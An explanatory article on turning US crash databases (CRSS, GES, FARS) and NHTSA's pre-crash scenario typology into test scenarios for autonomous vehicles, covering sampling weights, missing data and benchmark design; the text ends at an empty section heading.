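# Building autonomous vehicle test scenarios from national crash databases

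## Test scenarios and the three kinds of data behind them

An autonomous vehicle (AV) has an automated driving system that does the whole driving task, at least within set conditions, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and deciding what to do next. Developers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where the software drives a virtual car through virtual traffic. Someone has to choose which traffic situations to simulate. One source is the records of human drivers' crashes, which governments have collected for decades.

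### Why road testing is not enough

The obvious way to find out whether an AV is safe is to drive it and count the crashes. The trouble is that serious crashes are very rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far one would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through that mile without one. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the confidence C that its true rate is no worse than F is

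C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Showing with 95% confidence that an AV's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and longer if anyone died. Showing that the AV's rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take the same fleet more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

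The same method requires far fewer failure-free miles for less serious crashes, 3.9 million for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes of any kind. Fleets have also grown much larger since 2016. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries, but Waymo still publishes no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

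Road data also comes only after the cars are on the road, however many miles they drive, and Waymo's figures combine all of its software releases. An engineer who has to approve a new version cannot wait for another hundred million miles. In simulation, the engineer can run the same dangerous situation a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, without hurting anyone. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing for this reason, though they expected some uncertainty to remain.

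### What a scenario contains

"Scenario" has a fairly settled meaning in this field. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a scene as a snapshot of the road, the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over a period of time, beginning with an initial scene. A test scenario is therefore a description of a traffic situation in which a driving system is tested, including the road, the conditions, the road users and their actions over time.

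Many researchers organize scenario descriptions with a six-layer model, which *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) traces to PEGASUS, a German research project. The layers are the road, the traffic infrastructure along it, temporary changes such as a construction site, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio networks. Few tests need all six layers, and a test of a parking-garage system, for example, can omit the weather layer.

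A tester cannot judge from a scenario alone whether the car did well. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) gives the usual definition of a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing.

### One left turn at three levels of detail

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing scenarios in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, and most later work has adopted them. A left turn across the path of an oncoming car shows how they differ.

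A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in words. For example, at a four-way intersection with traffic lights, in daylight and on a dry road, the ego vehicle (the one that the system under test controls) drives straight through on green, and an oncoming car turns left across its path. Experts can discuss whether such a scenario belongs in the test programme, but a computer cannot run it.

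A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, and only at this level can a simulator run the scene. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 10 to 20 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Distance from the ego vehicle to the turning car's path when the car enters it | 15 to 80 m | 25 m |
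| Time for which the turning car blocks the way | 1.5 to 3.5 s | 2 s |

At 15 m/s the ego vehicle covers 25 metres in about 1.7 seconds, so it hits the turning car unless it slows down. If it starts to brake hard (7 m/s²) within 0.8 seconds, it arrives just after the turning car has cleared its path. If it takes a full second to start braking, it hits the car at about 9 m/s, or 20 miles per hour. If the ego vehicle starts ten metres further back, the turning car is gone before it arrives, and a system that never brakes passes the test. All of these runs share one functional scenario, which doesn't include the numbers that determine the outcome.

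Menzel and colleagues also allow a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each range and conditions that link parameters. Drivers turning left presumably want a longer gap when the oncoming car is fast, so a tester who draws speed and distance independently will produce many turns that hardly any real driver would attempt. Since the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and a tester has to choose which to use.

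The word "concrete" leaves two further choices open. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two senses in which people use it. A scenario can be concrete in its trajectories, meaning every road user's path through time, or only in its attributes. A crash record that gives "left turn, daylight, dry road, 35 mph limit" has definite attributes but no trajectories. The other choice is how the turning car behaves. It can follow a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does, or it can have a goal (get through the turn) and a driver model that reacts. Steimle and colleagues count both as ways to specify a scenario. With a fixed path, the turning driver will never brake or hurry to avoid the crash, though a real driver might.

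The choice of ego vehicle also changes what a crash tests. If the system under test controls the turning car, the same crash tests whether it judges a gap correctly, and braking matters little.

### From single scenarios to a library

One test scenario is not enough to approve a car, so developers use a scenario library, an organised set of scenarios, ideally with a figure for how often each one occurs. They fit the library to the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the system is meant to drive. A pile-up on a snowy interstate is a poor test for a system that will never drive there. Waymo, for example, compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, not freeways, and notes that the cities it serves have no appreciable snowfall.

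The share of tests that a car passes is not a crash rate, because somebody chose the situations being tested. A car that passes 95% of the scenarios in a library may be excellent or dreadful, depending on what the other 5% are and how often they occur on real roads. It is therefore worth asking of any library which situations its builders chose, how often each occurs, and how exactly a simulator can replay it. The answers depend mostly on where the situations came from, and the three main sources have very different strengths.

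**Coded police reports.** After a crash, a police officer fills in a form, and trained staff convert it into standard codes for the national databases. Because these databases cover so many crashes, no other source gives as much information about which kinds happen and how often. American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes in 2022, according to figures that Waymo cites, and the national sample, CRSS, weights its records to represent all police-reported crashes in the country. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police, so the mildest crashes are the most under-counted. For a simulator, the lack of motion data is a bigger gap. In the left-turn crash, the codes would show that one vehicle was turning left and another going straight, along with the light, the weather and the worst injury. The officer may have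 estimated a speed, but nobody measured the distance between the cars when the turn began or how long the turning car blocked the way. Police codes are therefore enough to build roughly a functional scenario, and the numbers have to come from elsewhere.

**Reconstructed crashes.** To reconstruct a crash, an investigator works backwards from skid marks, damage, the vehicles' recorders or video to estimate each vehicle's path and speed before impact. The result is close to a concrete scenario. Researchers can then re-run the crash with the system under test in place of one of the drivers, a method known as counterfactual simulation. Reconstruction takes a lot of labour. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one team that worked from written crash descriptions and ended up with 18 usable concrete scenarios. The same survey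 lists low cost and little labour among the advantages of accident data, which seems true of reports that have already been written and coded, but not of reconstructions. A few dozen cases also cannot show how common each kind of crash is, particularly when the investigators picked them for their severity. The paths are also only estimates, and in the left-turn example an error of a few metres in the starting distance can turn a crash into a miss.

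**Naturalistic driving data** consists of recordings of ordinary traffic, made by instrumented cars, roadside sensors or drones. The highD dataset, for example, contains vehicle paths from drone footage of German highways. Zhou and colleagues describe a 157-kilometre stretch of highway with 1,777 sensors, which tracks tens of thousands of vehicles with an average error of about 2 metres along the road and 2 km/h in speed. Since the recordings already contain the motion, making concrete scenarios mostly means cutting them into segments. *scenario.center* (2024), a database project, cuts long recordings into segments limited in space and time and assigns an ego vehicle to each.

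The recordings rarely contain a crash. American vehicles drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and 10.5 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes, or about one for every 300,000 miles. A project that records 100,000 miles of driving should therefore expect about a third of one crash, and a far smaller fraction of a serious one. Zhou and colleagues borrow the phrase "curse of rarity" for this problem, which also defeats road testing, the method the recordings were supposed to replace. Researchers often use near-crashes instead, events in which a driver avoided a crash only by a sudden evasive manoeuvre. Near-crashes are far more common, but it is an open question how much they resemble crashes, since in each of them somebody reacted in time.

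### The US crash databases

Most American work on crash-based scenarios draws on a few databases from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The databases' abbreviations are easy to mix up.

- **FARS**, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, has covered crashes in which someone died since 1975.
- **GES**, the General Estimates System, was a national sample of police-reported crashes of every severity, from 1988 to 2015.
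- **CRSS**, the Crash Report Sampling System, replaced GES in 2016 with a redesigned sample of the same kind.
- **CDS**, the Crashworthiness Data System, was a much smaller sample, up to 2015, of crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing; investigators inspected the vehicles and the scene.
- **CISS**, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, is the successor to CDS and involves the same kind of inspection.
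- **NMVCCS**, the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, was a one-off study from 2005 to 2007 in which investigators went to the scene soon after the crash to find out what had led up to it.

FARS, GES and CRSS are collections of coded reports. CDS, CISS and NMVCCS come from crash investigations and supply much of the material for reconstructions. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* warns that CRSS estimates are not comparable with GES estimates, so a change in some type of crash between 2015 and 2016 may be due only to the new sample.

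## What a CRSS record contains

Suppose the left-turn crash from the previous section happened in 2024 and a police officer wrote a report on it. If the report enters CRSS, a scenario builder gets a set of codes and a sampling weight, which is the number of crashes nationwide that the record represents. Using either properly requires some knowledge of how reports enter CRSS.

### Three stages of sampling

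A report is eligible if the police completed it, at least one motor vehicle was travelling on a public road, and the crash caused damage, injury or death. More than six million reports a year meet these conditions. NHTSA has no practical way to sample directly from all of them, so it samples in three stages, which its *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) describes.

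NHTSA first grouped 3,117 counties into 707 units, each a county or a group of counties. From these it drew a sample of sites, giving units with more crashes a higher chance of selection. The 2024 sample had 61 sites, of which 60 cooperated. Within the sites, NHTSA selected 295 police jurisdictions, again favouring the larger ones, and 276 took part. Data collectors sorted the new reports from each jurisdiction into nine categories, or strata, and took reports at regular intervals from each category. This produced 51,807 reports. NHTSA removed 27 with missing or unreadable pages, 11 duplicates and 111 ineligible reports, leaving 51,658.

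The collectors send copies to a central office, where trained staff turn each report into about 120 data elements using only the officer's entries, diagram and written summary. The public data consist of 28 linked files. The main ones have one row per crash, per vehicle and per person, and smaller files cover details such as weather, driver distraction and the order of events.

### What one record stands for

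The weight is based on the report's chance of being sampled. For example, if a site had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, the jurisdiction 1 in 2 and the report 1 in 3, the combined chance is 1/30 and the base weight is 30. NHTSA then adjusts the base weights for sites, jurisdictions and reports it could not obtain, corrects for duplicates, and scales the result to match census population figures and the count of fatal crashes in FARS.

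To estimate how many crashes of some type occurred, an analyst adds up the weights of the matching records. The type's share of all crashes is

share = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of record i, and yᵢ is 1 if the record is of that type and 0 if it isn't.

The weights for 2024 add up to 6,180,241 crashes, so one record represents about 120 crashes on average. Few records have a weight near that average, because NHTSA deliberately samples some strata much more heavily than others. The first two columns of figures below are NHTSA's. The last column multiplies 120 by the ratio between them, so it only roughly indicates the weights in each stratum.

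| Stratum (a report goes into the first that fits) | Target share of sample | Estimated share of crashes | Crashes per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of someone outside a motor vehicle | 9% | 2.3% | 31 |
| Death or injury of a motorcycle or moped rider | 6% | 1.4% | 28 |
| Death or serious injury in a newer passenger vehicle | 4% | 0.3% | 9 |
| Death or serious injury in an older passenger vehicle | 7% | 1.4% | 24 |
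| Lesser injury in a newer passenger vehicle | 14% | 5.3% | 45 |
| Medium or heavy truck, or bus | 6% | 9.0% | 180 |
| Lesser injury in an older passenger vehicle | 12% | 14.0% | 140 |
| Newer passenger vehicle, no injuries | 22% | 23.9% | 130 |
| All other crashes | 20% | 42.4% | 250 |

"Newer" means no more than four years old. The uneven sampling gives analysts enough cases of the crashes that interest them most, including those with pedestrians, motorcycles and commercial vehicles (Zhang, Noh and colleagues, *Crash Report Sampling System*, 2019).

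A scenario library built by counting records will therefore have badly wrong proportions. Crashes that kill or injure a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a motor vehicle have a target of 9% of the sample but are 2.3% of crashes, so the raw count overstates them about fourfold. The distortion was similar in 2016, the first year of data, when these crashes were 8.29% of records but 2.32% of weighted crashes, according to another report titled *Crash Report Sampling System* (Zhang, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019).

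The right share of tests isn't necessarily 2.3%. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 39,254 traffic deaths, of which 8,553, or 22%, were of people outside vehicles, not counting motorcyclists. If a library follows the frequency of crashes, these people's share of the tests will be about a tenth of what it would be in a library based on deaths. Either choice is defensible, and the extra pedestrian records are useful for both because they are more varied. But the builder has to keep the weights, or nobody can later convert test results into a national rate.

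### The codes that describe the situation

For scenario work, the most useful elements are those that describe the moments before the crash. Coders fill them in separately for each vehicle. This is one plausible coding of the left-turn crash:

| Element | Turning car | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-event movement | Turning left | Going straight |
| Critical event | This vehicle turning left | Other vehicle encroaching into lane from opposite direction |
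| Attempted avoidance manoeuvre | None | Braking |
| Crash type | Turn across path, initial opposite directions (turning) | Turn across path, initial opposite directions (going straight) |

The first three rows are the pre-crash variables. The pre-event movement is what the vehicle was doing before its driver realised something was wrong, or just before impact if the driver never reacted. The critical event is what made the crash imminent. Its nearly 60 possible codes include a burst tyre, a slower vehicle ahead, a pedestrian in the road and a car pulling out of a driveway. The avoidance manoeuvre is the driver's response, such as braking, steering left, or both at once. Two other elements record whether the vehicle was skidding and whether it had left its lane or the road before impact.

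Since each vehicle has its own codes, a builder can put the system under test in either car. The codes can't be taken too literally, though. The critical event covers only a vehicle's first impact, so later collisions in a pile-up have no pre-crash codes. The coder also has to infer from the report when a driver noticed the danger, and the officer presumably had to rely on what the drivers admitted.

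The crash type condenses the geometry into a single code for each vehicle. NHTSA's diagram of the codes has six broad categories:

- one driver alone;
- two vehicles on the same road in the same direction;
- two vehicles on the same road in opposite directions;
- a vehicle turning;
- vehicles on crossing paths;
- a remainder that includes backing.

These categories contain 13 configurations, such as rear-end, head-on and turn across path. This is the closest CRSS comes to a ready-made functional scenario. Researchers have gone further and sorted CRSS intersection crashes into 55 scenario types, which a later section covers. Pooling 2023 data with other years needs care because NHTSA used a shorter list that year to simplify data collection, then returned to the full list for 2024.

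CRSS also has a file for the sequence of events. Each row is one event, numbered in order, and lists the vehicle, the object or vehicle it hit, and the areas of impact, usually as positions on a clock face. For example, a car might run off the road to the right, hit a guardrail, cross the centre line and strike an oncoming truck. The crash type describes only how this crash began, and the sequence adds what came next. The file adds little for the left-turn crash, which may have a single row for the collision itself. The rows have no times, so the file doesn't show whether half a second or three seconds passed between hitting the guardrail and hitting the truck.

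### Light, weather, junctions and signals

Other elements describe the surroundings, and a builder can use them to select crashes that fit a system's ODD. The light codes separate daylight, dawn, dusk, and darkness with or without street lighting. The junction codes distinguish an intersection from its approaches, a driveway or a ramp, and another element gives the intersection's shape, such as four-way, T or roundabout. Codes for each vehicle give the number of lanes, speed limit, curve, slope, road surface and traffic control, including whether a signal was working.

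A coder can record several weather conditions for one crash, but the main crash file keeps only one, chosen by a fixed order of priority in which rain comes before fog. A search of that file for fog therefore misses every crash that happened in both. The separate weather file, available since 2020, lists all the conditions. The traffic control codes show that a signal was present, but not its colour. In the left-turn crash, it matters whether the oncoming car had a green light or ran a red one, and the only possible clue is a citation in another file.

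CRSS has a further file for pedestrians and cyclists, which coders fill in with a dedicated crash-typing tool. It records where the person was, the initial directions of the person and the driver, the driver's manoeuvre and the part of the intersection. This is more geometric detail than CRSS holds for two-car crashes, so the pedestrian records are a better starting point for scenarios than most.

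### What the record leaves out

The files contain no paths, distances or times. The closest they come to motion data is travel speed, the speed before the crash "as reported by the investigating officer". It is not clear which moment before the crash this refers to, and braking can change a car's speed a great deal in two seconds. When the report gives no speed, the coder enters "not reported" or "reported as unknown". NHTSA publishes missing rates only for elements whose missing values it estimates, and travel speed is not one of them, so an analyst has to count the missing speeds in the file for the relevant year. The speed limit, recorded in steps of 5 mph, can be used instead, but it is a weak substitute for crashes caused by speeding.

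The public files also leave out the officer's written summary and sketch. Coders read the summary, but a builder cannot, even though the officer may well have written down that someone in the next lane waved the turning driver through. The public files have no map coordinates either. They give a broad region, an urban or rural flag, and numbers for the site and police jurisdiction, so a builder cannot look up the real intersection and copy its layout. For physical evidence, the builder has to turn to crash investigations such as CISS.

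The public CRSS files do not show which vehicles, if any, were driving themselves when they crashed. In 2019 NHTSA began to collect three elements on driving automation: whether a vehicle had any, its highest level, and the level in use at the time of the crash. Few states had a matching field on their report forms, and coders mostly had to enter "not reported". After checks found inconsistent and potentially misleading results, NHTSA withdrew the elements from the public files, including those for 2019.

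### Gaps and how NHTSA fills them

The elements that matter for scenarios are fairly complete where NHTSA publishes a missing rate. In the 2024 files, the pre-event movement is unknown or unreported for 1.5% of vehicles. The figures for crashes are 0.5% for light, 3.1% for weather and 0.1% for the type of junction location. The data for modeling drunk drivers are much weaker than the data for modeling left turns, because alcohol involvement is unknown for 39.1% of crashes and the alcohol element for individual people is missing in 48.3% of cases.

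NHTSA imputes missing values in 25 elements, using a regression model to estimate each one from the other information about the crash. The files store the completed version of each element beside the original, with the suffix "_IM". Imputation matters little for light, where it affects one crash in 200, but it supplies more than a third of the values in the completed alcohol column. Because NHTSA fills each gap with a single value instead of a set of plausible ones, an analyst who treats a completed column as observed data will be too confident in the result. NHTSA imputes only one of the three pre-crash variables, the movement, so a critical event or avoidance manoeuvre that the coder could not determine stays unknown.

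A low missing rate does not prove that the data were coded carefully. In 2019, stricter quality control raised the unknown rate for one element, whether the crash was within an interchange, to more than 60%. The next year NHTSA gave coders a tool for locating the crash, and the rate fell to about 7%. It is now 0.1%. NHTSA also attributes the recent rise in missing alcohol data to better quality control, which suggests that coders had previously recorded some values that the crash reports did not support.

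### Small groups and large errors

CRSS is a sample, so every count has a standard error, a measure of how far estimates would vary if NHTSA drew the sample again. NHTSA designed the system for national estimates and warns that figures for smaller groups may have large standard errors. For users without specialist software it gives an approximate formula. For an estimated number of crashes X in 2024,

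SE(X) = exp(1.73756 + 0.41613 ln X + 0.01884 (ln X)²).

An estimate of a million crashes has a standard error of about 65,000, or 6.5%. At 10,000 crashes the error is about 13%, and at 1,000 it is about 25%, which puts the 95% range at roughly 500 to 1,500.

The formula averages over many kinds of crash and can understate the uncertainty for a rare type. At the average weight of 120, a type with 1,000 crashes a year has only about eight records. The chance variation in a count of eight is about 35%, before allowing for the records coming from just 60 sites. If the same 1,000 crashes injured pedestrians, heavier sampling would yield about 32 records and reduce the chance variation to about 18%.

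Scenario builders run into the problem quickly because they combine conditions. There may be many records of left turns across oncoming traffic, but few of left turns at a T-intersection, at dusk, in rain, with a braking oncoming driver. Some combinations will have no records at all, but they may still belong in the library. By the usual rule for zero counts, the data would still be compatible with an average of about three records a year, or some 360 real crashes at the average weight.

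Pooling the years 2016 to 2024 gives about 469,000 records, which helps with rare crash types. However, the sites are largely the same from year to year, so any local peculiarity stays in the data and pooling helps less than it would with new sites each year. NHTSA also warns that treating the records as a simple random sample may severely bias both the estimates and their standard errors.

### Crashes that never reach the police

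Weighting cannot correct for crashes that have no police report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported (see the previous section). In 2024 the police reported 1,676,700 injury crashes and 4,467,244 damage-only crashes. If the same percentages held that year, the true figures were about 2.5 million and 11.2 million, and the police recorded about 45% of all crashes.

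Underreporting changes the mix of a library as well as the total. Correcting for it would mean multiplying each damage-only record by 2.5 and each injury record by about 1.5. Crash types that rarely hurt anyone are therefore underrepresented in CRSS by a factor of up to 1.7 relative to types that usually do. A builder can apply these multipliers, but they are crude, because a driver who scrapes a pole alone at night presumably reports it less often than one who hits another car, and both crashes would get the same correction.

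What counts as reportable also varies with place and time. A crash without injuries generally has to cause more than a set amount of damage. Before 2018, officers at five CRSS sites in one state could enter the cost of damage as "unknown", which kept many minor crashes out of the count. When the state removed that option, the national estimate of damage-only crashes rose. In 2020, because of the pandemic, some police forces stopped attending damage-only crashes and took reports from the drivers instead, which CRSS doesn't sample. A jump in some type of minor crash between two years may therefore come from changes in reporting rather than in how people drove.

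CRSS samples only police-reported crashes. This matters little for a library of fatal or serious crashes, but it matters a lot when a developer compares a simulated AV's collisions of every severity with the human record. The simulator counts even the slightest contact, while human drivers report only about two in five of their damage-only crashes.

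## NHTSA's 37 pre-crash scenarios

Coded crashes must be sorted into types before they can serve as a scenario library. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) provides the typology that NHTSA's later scenario work builds on. It uses 2004 data from GES, the forerunner of CRSS, and covers every police-reported crash that involved at least one light vehicle (a car, SUV, van or pickup). These crashes numbered about 5,942,000, or 96% of all police-reported crashes that year. Each type describes the vehicles' movements and the critical event just before the crash, so it is a functional scenario as defined in the first section.

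Two lists of crash scenarios predate NHTSA's 37. General Motors' list described 44 crashes in narrative detail. In one, a driver stops and waves another car through, and a third driver, unaware of this, hits that car. In another, the driver's foot misses the brake pedal. National crash databases don't code such details, so the list was hard to update with new data. The Department of Transportation's list of 65 scenarios was based on the codes in those databases but left out crashes with more than two vehicles.

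Najm and colleagues wanted a list that covered every crash and counted each one once. Double counting can overstate the combined benefit of safety systems. Two systems that each prevent 10% of crashes will together prevent about 20% if they prevent different crashes, but only about 10% if they prevent the same ones.

### The rules and their order

The method is a list of 46 rules in a fixed order, and a crash belongs to the first rule that it fits. Ten of the resulting categories, including hit-and-run and rollover on the road, were so small or vague that Najm and colleagues merged them into "other", which leaves 37 scenarios. The rules mostly use the crash type, the pre-event movement and the critical event, plus the traffic control and any violation with which the police charged a driver. In outline, the order is:

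1. vehicles without a driver, and vehicle failures such as a burst tyre;
2. loss of control;
3. running a red light or a stop sign;
4. leaving the road;
5. hitting an animal, pedestrian or cyclist;
6. backing into a vehicle, then conflicts between vehicles going the same way or opposite ways;
7. rear-end crashes, with separate rules for what the vehicle in front was doing;
8. turning and crossing at junctions;
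9. evasive action, objects in the road and the remainder.

The typology classifies crashes by cause before geometry because its purpose was to identify where crash avoidance systems could help. A driver who takes a bend too fast may leave the road, hit the car in front or sideswipe the one alongside. A system that detects the excessive speed would help in all three cases, so all three count as loss of control. The typology then splits many types in two, according to whether the vehicle was already making a maneuver such as turning or changing lanes.

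### One crash, several possible labels

Suppose the left-turn crash from the earlier sections happened in 2004. Both cars had drivers, neither had a mechanical failure or skidded, and the police charged nobody with running the light. Neither car left the road, and no animal, pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The crash types for same-direction, opposite-direction and rear-end conflicts do not match either, so none of the first 27 rules applies. The crash fits the 28th rule, which requires a traffic signal and a crash type of "turn across path, initial opposite directions". It is counted among the 220,000 cases of "left turn across path from opposite directions at signalized junctions", 3.7% of the total.

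A small change in the record can move a left turn across oncoming traffic at a signal into a different scenario. If the turning car slid on a wet road, the crash becomes a loss of control. If the police charged the oncoming driver with running a red light, it counts as a red-light violation, although the cars' paths are identical. Without a signal, it falls into a separate scenario with another 190,000 crashes. A builder who wants every left turn across oncoming traffic should therefore search by crash type code rather than scenario label. The two left-turn scenarios together contain 6.9% of crashes, so these turns account for at least that share.

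A crash counts as "running stop sign" only if a police officer charged a driver with a violation. There were 48,000 such crashes. Crashes in which a driver ran the sign but wasn't charged are mostly counted among the 264,000 on straight crossing paths at junctions without signals, where the driver typically stops properly and then pulls out too soon. An AV would need different skills to avoid each kind of crash. The red-light rule is looser because it also includes several types of crossing-path crash at a signal without any charge, presumably because the two drivers can't both have had a green light.

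As a check, Najm and colleagues read 236 police reports from Massachusetts and assigned each to a scenario by hand. They counted only one as a failure, a crash in which a towed car sideswiped six parked cars. "Lead vehicle stopped" was the most common scenario at 17%, close to its national share. But 12 reports, or 5%, went into "other", compared with 0.6% nationally, and the check doesn't show whether a second reader would have sorted the reports the same way.

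### Counting crashes, costs and lost years

Najm and colleagues ranked the scenarios by number of crashes, economic cost and functional years lost, which is the sum of years of life lost to death and years of capacity lost to injury. To calculate cost and years lost, they converted police injury codes into medical severity levels, using a table derived from 1982 to 1986 data, and assigned a dollar cost and a number of years to each level. A death counts as $977,208 and 42.7 years, and a minor injury as $10,562 and 0.07 years, so one death equals about 93 minor injuries in cost but 610 in years lost.

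This table contains the eight most frequent scenarios and three others that change places sharply:

| Scenario | Crashes in 2004 | Share of crashes | Share of cost | Share of years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 16.4% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Control loss, no prior action | 529,000 | 8.9% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Turning at a junction without signals | 435,000 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
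| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 | 7.2% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Changing lanes, same direction | 338,000 | 5.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Leaving the road, no prior manoeuvre | 334,000 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Animal, no prior manoeuvre | 305,000 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Straight crossing paths, no signals | 264,000 | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Left turn across path, signals | 220,000 | 3.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Opposite directions, no prior manoeuvre | 124,000 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
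| Pedestrian, no prior manoeuvre | 39,000 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% |

The average pedestrian crash in the last row costs about 3.7 functional years, 15 times as many as the average "lead vehicle stopped" crash.

Najm and colleagues say that control loss, lead vehicle stopped and leaving the road are in the top five on every measure. But their own figures show slightly more crashes involving lane changes than leaving the road. The difference is under 5,000 crashes, which is far too small to be reliable when the figures come from a sample.

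A larger problem is that the deaths in the harm figures come from GES. Najm and colleagues did not take them from FARS, the complete record of fatal crashes, because it then lacked two codes that the rules need. Their proportions imply about 31,000 deaths in crashes of all vehicles in 2004, whereas FARS counted about 42,800. According to *Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS)*, a page from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, GES estimates of fatal crashes used to run well below the FARS counts, which indicates bias in GES. The deadliest scenarios, such as head-on and pedestrian crashes, probably account for a larger share of the harm than the table shows.

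### The update

Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, redid the analysis with five years of data, this time using FARS for fatal crashes and GES for police-reported crashes of all severities. They defined a new set of 36 scenarios in nine groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end and crossing paths. The nine groups covered 24,534 fatal crashes a year, or 94%, and about 5,020,000 police-reported crashes, or 89%.

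Under the 2007 rules, the same nine families would have covered about 93% of crashes. The drop to 89% may reflect the new definitions as much as any change on the roads, and the same may be true of a scenario's rise or fall between the two lists. The change of source for deaths could by itself move a scenario up the harm ranking. Rear-end crashes were the most common in both periods. None of the nine families is for backing, which matters for AVs.

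Both sets of statistics predate CRSS. In 2023, seven years after CRSS began, NHTSA researchers still used the 2011–2015 figures in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Salaani and colleagues). Scenario builders can apply the 2007 logic to newer data because CRSS still has the elements the rules require. But they would have to translate the codes, and the results would not be comparable with the GES figures.

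### From crash types to official tests

The typology's original purpose was to help design and evaluate driver-assistance systems. NHTSA has since used pre-crash scenarios to estimate how many crashes five groups of these systems could address. In 2015, it also decided that its consumer ratings program, the *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)*, would recommend cars whose automated emergency braking (AEB) meets the agency's performance criteria. AEB is a driver-assistance system that brakes by itself when a collision is imminent.

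NHTSA's track tests for AEB use three situations that match the typology, in which the lead vehicle is stopped, moving slowly or braking. In 2004 these scenarios accounted for 27% of crashes but only 15% of functional years lost, so the statistics strongly support testing them but give less support for testing only them. The test parameters, such as an approach at 25 mph to a stationary target, had to come from other sources.

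For automated driving, NHTSA's researchers have relied less on crash counts. In 2021, NHTSA picked five example scenarios after reviewing both the crash typologies and lists of "behavioral competencies", which are things an automated vehicle should be able to do. Rao and colleagues then added six more:

- a stopped vehicle that comes into view suddenly;
- straight crossing paths;
- an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane;
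- parking and reversing;
- work zones;
- emergency vehicles and school buses.

The typology has clear counterparts for crossing paths and oncoming traffic, but none for work zones or school buses. The scenarios for those came from the competency lists and a review of special vehicles. In both reports, the researchers also had a narrower aim than a national test programme, since they wanted to find out which elements a scenario description needs.

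NHTSA also plans a rule on assessing the performance of automated driving systems (RIN 2127-AM99). The typology could provide a list of situations and their frequency among human drivers for such a rule, but not a passing threshold.

### CARLA's benchmark

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator, and its Leaderboard is a public benchmark on which research teams compare their driving software. The Leaderboard's first version drew ten traffic situations from the NHTSA typology, including a loss of control on a bad road surface, a lead vehicle that brakes, cross traffic that runs a red light and an unprotected left turn. The simulator triggers them at chosen places along the route the software drives. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

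This benchmark uses crash statistics only to choose situations. Its score does not weight them by national crash frequency, so a system that handles common crash types and fails on rare ones can score the same as one that does the reverse. The benchmark's designers set the parameters that make a situation easy or hard. A later version added situations that the typology has no category for, such as a car door opening in the vehicle's path. CrashSim, a scenario generator covered in a later section, also starts from the typology but takes the motion in its scenarios from recorded driving.

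### A British alternative

Researchers can use an algorithm to group accidents instead of writing rules in advance. Esenturk and colleagues at the University of Warwick did this with STATS19, Britain's national record of road injury accidents known to the police. In 2021 they related accident severity to the road, weather, vehicle and driver, and used the results to identify the combinations with the highest risk. In 2022 they clustered accidents with similar codes and developed test scenarios from the clusters. The work contributes to Safety Pool, a shared scenario library in which Warwick is a partner.

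Clustering can find combinations that nobody thought to define, such as a particular manoeuvre on a particular kind of road after dark. The NHTSA tables are poor at showing such combinations because they list light, weather and speed limit separately for each type. The "typical scenario" that accompanies them can also mislead. For control loss without prior action, the typical scenario has adverse weather, although 56% of those crashes happened in clear weather. Clusters are less stable than NHTSA types, because they depend on the variables, the algorithm and the number of clusters that researchers choose. An NHTSA type keeps its meaning when new data arrive, provided the codes do not change. STATS19 leaves out damage-only accidents and, like CRSS, has no trajectories.

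### What "lead vehicle stopped" leaves open

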